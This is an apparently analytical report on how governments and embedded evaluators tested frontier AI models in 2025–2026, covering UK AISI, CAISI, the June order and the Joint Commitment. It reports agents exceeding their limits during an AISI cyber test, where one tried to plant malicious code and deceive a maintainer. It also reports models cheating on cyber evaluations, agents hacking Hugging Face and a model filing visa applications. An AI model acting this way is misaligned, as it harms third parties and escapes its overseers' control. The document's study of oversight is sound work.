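Britain's institute, AISI, says it had begun testing models before release by February 2024. In April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The American institute announced its first agreements with AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that August, according to MeriTalk. Before the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published accounts of both evaluations.

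After the change of president, CAISI renegotiated the American agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not specify which of the old terms changed. It reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. UK AISI announced its own collaboration with Microsoft on the same day.

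All of this testing is voluntary, as is the additional route to unreleased models that the June order created. A developer that disliked one set of results could refuse to hand over its next model. The testers could still use the public version, but they would lose access to the versions they learn the most from.

### From access to repair

OpenAI's work with UK AISI on biological misuse began in May 2025, when the institute started red-teaming (trying to defeat as an attacker would) the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers internal policy guidance, non-public safeguard prototypes, and "helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed.

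The testers need models without guardrails to see what a user could obtain if every safeguard failed, and models with guardrails to see how much effort it takes to defeat them. A government that tested only the public version could easily mistake a model's refusal for a lack of ability. Developers also frequently supply CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the US government can join the tests, and they give feedback through a task force of specialists in AI and national security.

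Even with good access, test results are easy to misread, and a score alone could lead a minister to underestimate or overestimate a model. UK AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes the capability it measures, so a test with a low cap can make a model look weaker than it is. In July 2026 it also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a model look stronger than it is.

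Testers report the weaknesses they find to the developer, which can fix them before attackers learn of them. OpenAI fixed the issues that CAISI reported in 2025 within one business day, according to LLMBase, a site that summarised the company's account. Anthropic wrote that both institutes had tested several versions of its safeguards and that their findings had helped it strengthen its tools against misuse. NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" at both companies. The closest figure to a total is still the "dozens" of fixed weaknesses that Narayan mentioned to Parliament.

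The accounts quoted here all reflect well on the people giving them. The companies chose which repairs to describe, and nobody has published how many weaknesses the institutes reported, how serious they were, or how many the developers did not fix. Without those figures, "dozens" could be nearly all of the reported weaknesses or a small fraction.

No one can compare the tested models with similar untested ones, because there are only a few frontier developers and the institutes choose the most capable models, so an untested model usually differs in other ways too. The companies' own staff might have found the same faults a week later. Still, OpenAI's one-day repair suggests that CAISI told it something it didn't know, since a company has little reason to leave a fault open when it can fix it that quickly.

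The institutes could improve this record without helping attackers. Twice a year, they could publish how many weaknesses they had reported to each developer, how many the developer already knew about, and how many it had fixed within 90 days.

### Did testing delay any releases?

The developers' 2025 accounts of this work describe better safeguards but no postponed launches. This may be partly by design. OpenAI wrote that UK AISI's biological red-teaming was an ongoing collaboration not tied to an individual launch. This arrangement lets testers keep looking for faults after release, but it also means that no launch has to wait for the testing.

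The best evidence of delay comes from inside OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the company's restructuring, quotes trial testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed models on other occasions. The reasons are not public, so it is unclear whether a government finding prompted any of these delays. The testimony does show that people with a recognised power to delay a launch have used it. CAISI and UK AISI can only give advice, and a developer may release a model anyway.

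### What officials learned about the field

Testing has also helped governments judge how long they have before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the cyber skills of the newest closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. By the summer of 2026, UK AISI had found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

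This is useful because nobody can recall an open model after its release, while a company can still restrict a closed one. If a closed model gains a worrying cyber skill in January, officials should now expect an open model with a similar skill between May and August. Governments can test open models without an agreement, but they need one to learn about a closed model before its release, when the warning is most useful.

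### Nineteen unauthorised actions

UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026, during one of the institute's own cyber tests.

The institute was comparing two simulated networks in which agents had to solve a security challenge. It had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as was standard in its cyber testing. It ran seven models a total of 122 times.

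| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these percentages are a poor guide to how the two models would compare elsewhere. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions that went beyond the task, in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and used what it had left online, so the runs were not independent.

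In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute took a fair share of the blame. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible by permitted means, but agents also broke the limits in some runs with sound instructions. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and general monitoring raised a security alert only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert.

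The case is good evidence that joint testing can produce knowledge new to both sides. As late as December 2025, no model in UK AISI's tests had spontaneously shown harmful behaviour of this kind. The case is much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because neither model was publicly available in the configuration tested. UK AISI also could not tell how far the agents had treated the internet as part of an exercise.

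The institute promised tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. On 1 October it published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained. It had also developed a new evaluation that tests for similar attacks in simulation. In that evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than the company's earlier models had. An institute can repeat such a test on every new model, which makes it more useful to a developer than an account of a single incident.

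Publishing the incident did not end the relationship. OpenAI thanked the institute for its work and said it looked forward to continuing the collaboration, and UK AISI was still testing the most capable models in December. This is some evidence that an institute can keep its access without flattering developers. But it was an easy case, because the institute had made mistakes of its own, and a company that withdrew just after such a report would have looked as if it had something to hide.

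### Which governments get access

The United States and Britain have the best access because each has something to offer. Anthropic says governments have expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out how attackers think, which it can use to improve its defences.

Other governments mostly get methods and findings. In May 2026, UK AISI agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute and to work with it on best practice. In June, UK AISI and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety. An international network of institutes also met in Seoul to work on evaluation methods. A ministry can learn a good deal this way, but it can't run its own tests on a model without access to it.

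EU authorities were reportedly frustrated over their access to Anthropic's models, which suggests that legal power does not guarantee access. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, but a formal request takes time, whereas a developer can give a new model within days to an institute it already works with.

As a result, a few American companies decide which governments can examine their models early. They have good reasons to be selective, since each additional tester is another place from which a dangerous model could leak. UK AISI's July incident shows that even an experienced institute can lose control of a test. But a power grid in Poland is as exposed to a model's new cyber skill as one in Ohio, and the Polish government needs a warning just as much. Developers could meet some of that need by letting UK AISI or CAISI share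 a short summary of the relevant results, but not the model, with other governments before release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting private evaluators to their offices. No government takes part, so these arrangements are not strategic dialogue, but the evaluators may see things that government testers do not.

Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that this is too late because a model can do damage while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can check those by questioning the model. Apollo has an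 interest in this conclusion, since it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. UK AISI has begun to test frontier companies' internal monitors as well as their models.

Anthropic was the first company to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. The six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require redactions.

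OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics complained that the company delivered much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved.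 OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The critics have the stronger case, because one of the evaluators agrees with them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the laboratory's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as selected internal evaluations and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make unreasonable refusals embarrassing.

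Transluce controls its own report, with two large exceptions. OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more serious, since a main reason to work inside a company is to see models that outsiders can't. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which has twice asked for delays, will receive the complete version.

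In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The right to disclose redactions matters because, as the theory of verifiable disclosure suggests, readers can draw conclusions from missing evidence only if they know it is missing.

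Redaction was hardly a problem eight months earlier, when METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The two reports had different subjects, so the comparison is imperfect. But deeper access probably does lead to heavier redaction, because evaluators who see more of how a company builds its models learn more that would help a rival. Readers have to accept much of the November report on the strength of METR's reputation.

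Another problem is who pays the evaluators. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, but Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is right, because an evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

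UK AISI and CAISI don't have that problem, since taxpayers fund them, but their independence has limits too. They rely on developers' goodwill for access, and they belong to governments that want those developers' investment. They also differ in how much they publish. UK AISI named the two models behind its July incident and described its own mistakes. CAISI has published a count of its evaluations but far less about what most of them found. METR, even with a company's redactions, told readers more about Anthropic's progress in October than CAISI did.

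The field is also small enough for roles to overlap. UK AISI intends to have METR review the July incident, in which Anthropic's model took most of the unauthorised actions, while METR staff work in Anthropic's offices. METR may well be the most competent reviewer available, but it would be better placed to criticise both UK AISI and Anthropic if it published the terms of the review before starting.

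Government testers could also make embedded evaluation more useful by reading the material redacted from public reports. Anthropic told METR that it redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". UK AISI and CAISI do not build frontier models, so this concern gives Anthropic little reason to refuse them the full report. Anthropic might still worry about leaks, or about officials who later take jobs with its rivals. A secure reading room and a waiting period before officials could take such jobs would address much of that worry. With the full report, a government would know at least as much about the company's progress as the six non-profit staff who visited it.

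## The United States from June to December 2026

Government testers would need a settled way of dealing with Anthropic before they could read the evidence it redacted from METR's report. The White House tried several approaches in 2026, moving between April and December from improvised handling of one alarming model to a presidential order, an unpublished framework, a signed accord and a time-limited task force.

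The dates of events can rule out some explanations for what happened. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, so that attack can't be the reason for an order that President Trump signed in June. Dates also show who asked for what before a decision changed, and whether officials kept meeting companies when nothing had just gone wrong. But a history of eight months in one country can't show that any of these arrangements made a model safer, because there is no similar year without the lobbying or the accidents to compare it with. Much of the evidence about the meetings also comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

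### The order Trump did not sign

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Mythos, could help hackers mount devastating attacks on critical infrastructure if it became widely available. The company gave access only to the US government and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to a few American technology and financial companies that make software on which much of the internet depends. This let defenders look for security flaws before attackers could. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that they had reportedly found thousands of flaws.

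Officials had no procedure for a model like Mythos, so they improvised. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from letting more companies use it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by UK AISI and OpenAI, but the US government did not scrutinise OpenAI's plans for wider access in the same way. This unequal treatment is the best argument for the order that followed. The alternative to the order in May was review at officials' discretion, though opponents tended to compare it with no review at all.

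Departments spent weeks arguing over the draft. The Commerce Department wanted its testing centre, CAISI, to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already running much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

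On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on the plan, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Trump was to sign the order two days later with technology executives present. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand, while some of them were still travelling to Washington.

Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Trump had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, whose companies would have faced the new review. He had also spoken to the investor David Sacks, who had stepped down as his AI adviser in March. Sacks had reportedly attended briefings on the order that week and indicated he would not oppose it. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks then told Trump that voluntary vetting would in practice be a licensing regime, and that a later administration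 could easily make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the order.

Reporters disagree about how much the calls mattered. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor attributed the delay more to Musk and the others, who found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. These explanations may all be true, and no outsider can say which was decisive.

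The text of the order, which Trump signed twelve days later on 2 June, is better evidence. Lawyers and lobbyists compared it with the May draft. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was to cut the time the government would have with a model before release from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had asked for 14. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes one other difference, a slightly larger role for the Secretary of Commerce. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result a minor win for the industry and thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle and lost the war.

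The objectors got a shorter review, but this did not address what was reportedly Sacks's main complaint, that a voluntary system might become compulsory. A shorter review was reasonable to want. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, as UK AISI found, it grows by about half in 90 days and by about 15% in 30. A long review also delays access for people who would use the model to fix their own software. But anyone could have made these arguments, and officials had already been negotiating the text for weeks when three well-connected men made them by telephone.

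Public opinion, however, favored government oversight. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week urging him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79% wanted government testing and 87% wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model. The institute campaigns for such measures, so the wording of its questions may have encouraged support, but the majorities are large enough that some bias would not account for them.

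### What the June order does

In the order's main provisions on AI models, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to produce two things in consultation with other parts of government (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

One was a classified benchmark of how good a model is at cyber operations. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models cross it. Because the benchmark tests only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

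The other was a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and officials can also jointly choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A separate provision set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

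The order places the period of up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". That may be much earlier than the public release, which most reports give as the end of the period. A developer could give a model to the government on 1 March and to selected banks and software companies on 31 March, then sell it to everyone else in May. The government would then have the model 30 days before the other partners and about two months before the public. The order does not say what happens when a developer has no trusted partners and releases directly to the public. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered only a few days would still be within the wording.

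The order also bars anyone from reading the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as their legal basis for requiring a licence, though Congress could still pass a law and officials could still use powers they already have.

*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before allowing them back. In July officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to a cyber model.

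This is an awkward background for a voluntary scheme. A threat of compulsion can make voluntary promises more reliable, as the theory of relational contracts predicts, because a developer that abandons them has something to lose. But developers will also have noticed that after Anthropic publicly warned about its own model in April, officials restricted its partners and, for a time, its products. Officials might have done the same if Anthropic had said nothing, but a company deciding how frankly to describe its next model can't be sure they would have.

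The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presented the order as a way to get an "early look" at powerful models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but points to the lasting institutions it builds, including benchmarks that the NSA administers. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that officials might use the review period to extract concessions, and that a secret threshold lets them widen or narrow the scheme without telling anyone. Sacks's fear therefore had some basis, although his preferred remedy would have left Anthropic and OpenAI subject to the same officials with fewer rules.

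### The August framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later the White House said it had met the deadline but would not describe the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with companies. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present, and other outlets add Google. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful were present when officials discussed the framework itself. Both accounts may be right, since there seems to have been more than one meeting that day.

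Officials did not publish the document, so the only accounts of its contents come from people who heard about them. The table follows Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), with Nolan's additions.

| Subject | What sources reported | What stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
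| Open models | Left out, with no restrictions once released | Whether a developer could submit one anyway |
| Timing | Up to 30 days, with a version as close to release as possible | Whether officials would see earlier versions |
| Handling | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access | Whose employees |
| Reviewers | Officials from several agencies | Who decides if they disagree |
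| Trusted partners | Early access for some | Who they are, and whether foreign governments qualify |

The reported limit on employees' access could apply to company staff or only to government officials, which would be very different schemes. Nolan takes the report to mean that a company's own staff would lose some access to their model while the government examined it. That would be significant, because companies use unreleased models internally and OpenAI's escaped agents had been running on one. But the order had already called for protection against insider risk when the government holds a model, so the limit may cover only officials. A published sentence stating whom the limit covers would settle the question.

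#### Secrecy

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules for advanced AI, also objected. It described the framework as a rulebook to protect the public and said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." A White House official told Axios that the framework might be unclassified, but that this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

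The order classifies the benchmark for cyberattack skills, and that secrecy is easy to defend. Publishing the test would reveal to hostile states what the NSA can measure, and a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. Those reasons don't apply to the confidentiality rules, the list of reviewing agencies or the way officials choose trusted partners. The order doesn't classify these, and the official's answer included no reason for withholding them.

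Secrecy may also undermine the framework. Companies that did not get a briefing might stay out because they don't know enough about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Officials apparently told the invited companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, but it is unclear what they could promote without disclosing its contents.

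The government could safely publish how many models it had reviewed in the past six months, how long each review took, and how often officials had asked a developer to change something, because publishing these figures would not reveal any test questions.

#### Favour to large companies with closed models

Smaller developers and those with open models worried that rules made with a few dominant firms would suit those firms. They also worried that if the framework left out open models, customers might prefer closed models that they think of as "government-approved", although open models would avoid a review that could delay a release. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, made the opposite complaint on behalf of the large companies. According to TechCentral.ie, he wrote that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a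 handful of them.

The worry about approval seems weaker than the worry about who wrote the rules. Neither the threshold nor the framework is public, so a customer can't easily tell which models the government has examined unless the developer advertises it. But three developers saw the draft before anybody else and could tell officials which requirements would be expensive. Being chosen as a trusted partner is also valuable, because a bank that gets a model like Mythos a month before its competitors can fix its systems first. There is no published rule for how banks are chosen.

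The exclusion of open models is hard to reconcile with the order's purpose. Nobody can recall an open model, and if the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI measured holds, the excluded models will soon have the skills that worry the NSA. The government probably excluded them because of competition with China. Alibaba and DeepSeek were never going to join a voluntary American framework, so including open models would have burdened only American developers and others willing to cooperate. That is a fair reason not to delay those developers, but it doesn't justify refusing to examine their models.

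#### Security agencies in charge

Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". She co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put civilians in charge of federal oversight of frontier models.

The reply is that CAISI's experts, as Kahn points out, may lack the secret information and advanced cyber skills that parts of the intelligence community have. This justifies giving the NSA a role in designing cyberattack tests. It is a weaker reason for letting the NSA decide which models the scheme covers, because that decision is partly a judgement about how much risk the country should accept. The NSA could report scores while a civilian official, publicly answerable to Congress, sets the threshold. CAISI was the obvious place to start because it already had agreements with five developers and provision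 for classified testing.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues for light regulation of technology, made the opposite criticism. He told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor, through a "de facto licensing regime". His description fits what happened to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 better than the framework, which a developer can decline. But declining carries some risk when the officials who invite a company to volunteer can also restrict its exports.

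The administration could claim speed in its favour, having gone from a signed order to a working document in two months while Congress had passed nothing. Officials can also revise an unpublished framework quickly as models change, but developers then have to plan around rules that may change at short notice.

### The Joint Commitment

In July OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into other people's systems during tests. By September Anthropic had reported four such cases and Meta one. On 29 September Trump invited the heads of the largest AI companies to the White House, where six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

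The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that a company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use, and that stop it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
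3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is roughly how a bank supervises its own traders. The accord clearly improves on the earlier White House commitments by assigning responsibility to particular people. If a problem reaches the board committee and nothing happens, the directors can't easily claim that nobody told them. But the accord sets no standard for the controls to meet. A company could have all four layers and still decide, at every layer, that a dangerous model was acceptable.

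It also gives the government very little to do. In Mascellino's description of the four layers, information moves up through the company and stops at its board. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Microsoft's absence is more surprising than Amazon's because it had attended the August meeting and had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models before release. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and sell other developers' models through their cloud services, so their absence leaves a noticeable gap in an accord on frontier models. There was no penalty for not signing,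 and the White House had little else to persuade them with.

Reports from September name Musk's company as xAI, while the White House's December statement names SpaceX. Both refer to the same signatory, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. The promise that an independent board committee will oversee the models therefore presumably falls to SpaceX's board, which also oversees the company's rocket and satellite businesses.

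#### A promise with no penalty

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump defended the accord by saying that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused them.

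The first half of that defence is wrong, because his own government's CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. The second half misses the point of the accord. The FBI can arrest a criminal who uses a model to rob a bank, but in the incidents that led to the meeting, companies had lost control of their own tests and no such criminal was involved.

Zuckerberg offered a better defence, telling reporters that the accord was "a start" and would not be the only thing the companies ever did. With Congress at an impasse, the realistic alternative that week was probably no federal agreement at all. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, took a similar view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026). He welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but noted that other questions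 about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Pascal is right that a company in a race will cut corners if somebody else pays for the accident. But liability cases take years to get through the courts, while auditors can find a faulty test environment next month. The accord could complement liability, and a board committee's minutes would be useful evidence in a lawsuit.

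A company that makes a public safety promise it never meant to keep may face a penalty that Trump did not mention. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might one day argue that such a promise was deceptive. Trump left the commission off his list of agencies, but five days later he put its chairman on his new AI task force.

### The Super Intelligence Force

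Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and Wiles, and Trump said it would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers.

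The Force's membership strengthens Trahan's objection, because an intelligence chief leads the group and none of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, whose centre has done most of the civilian testing. But the Force is due to consult a much wider range of people than were invited on 4 August. If it does hear from religious groups and hospitals, it will have done something that was not attempted for the framework.

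The Force took its first action before its first official meeting. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. After this incident, the Force's leaders warned every AI company that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not say how many hours count as a delay or what they would do to a company that was late.

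The Force met on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the members asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules.

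*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the accord, while Michael would build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The warning system could outlast everything else in this history. If a company must decide each time whether a strange event deserves a call to the White House, it will often decide not to call. With a form that has fixed categories and a deadline, the company doesn't have to make that decision.

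The Force's short term helps people focus, but it also gives companies less reason to put effort into a relationship that is scheduled to end. Developers dealt mainly with CAISI in the spring, then with the Treasury, the NSA and CISA over the order, and now deal with a group under Clayton that might dissolve in February. The Force can reduce this problem by announcing early who will take over its reporting system and its working group.

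### The December deadlines

On 3 December the leaders of the Force met representatives of the six signatories, and the White House published dates for promises that previously had none. The table lists the dates from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and adds what an outsider could check.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
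| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company names the people |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the announcement appeared, and what is in it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, since the standards are internal |
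| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a compliance review by independent members of the board, meeting as a committee | Whether the company says that the meeting took place |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does, in the sense that companies now have deadlines they can miss. As things stood in September, a company could have said for years that it was still preparing to appoint an auditor, but from January a reporter can ask who the auditor is.

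The promises are modest. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will write their own minimum standards, and the board committees need only "aim" to meet. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models do not access technical systems "in unexpected ways". This is a sensible response to the summer's accidents, but it covers only one kind of danger.

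Some companies may already have done most of what the promise requires, since Anthropic and OpenAI both use outside evaluators. It is unclear whether those evaluators count as auditors. An auditor can ordinarily demand documents and refuse to sign, while Transluce, for example, sees only what OpenAI approves. If the White House accepts any outside evaluator as an auditor, the companies will have to change almost nothing to keep the promise.

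The Seoul promises of 2024 also had a deadline, and most of the companies produced documents, but these contained few usable thresholds. This time there are only six companies and the president's officials are watching, so a larger share will probably deliver. The quality of what they deliver is much harder to predict. The White House could improve it simply by publishing a list on 1 February showing which of the five promises each company had kept and what evidence it had given.

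### Exchange or emergency meetings?

No part of this history was a sale, so it counts as strategic dialogue if the exchanges recurred, went both ways and concerned future questions. If the companies and the government met only when something had gone wrong, that was crisis management.

| Date | Contact | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Officials brief companies on the draft order | Anthropic's warning about Mythos |
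| 4 August | Staff go through the framework with companies | The 60-day deadline in the June order |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the Joint Commitment | The summer's incidents and calls to slow development |
| Week of 12 October | The Force warns developers to report incidents promptly | An Anthropic model's visa applications |
| 3 December | The Force and the signatories agree dates | The Joint Commitment |

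Three of the five meetings followed an alarm. The other two followed earlier documents, which is more encouraging. The August meeting would probably have taken place even if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment, because Trump had set the deadline before they escaped. In December, the same six companies met officials about the text they had signed nine weeks earlier. That meeting is the clearest case of participants returning to finish something, though it was not purely routine, because they also discussed recent discoveries in cryptography.

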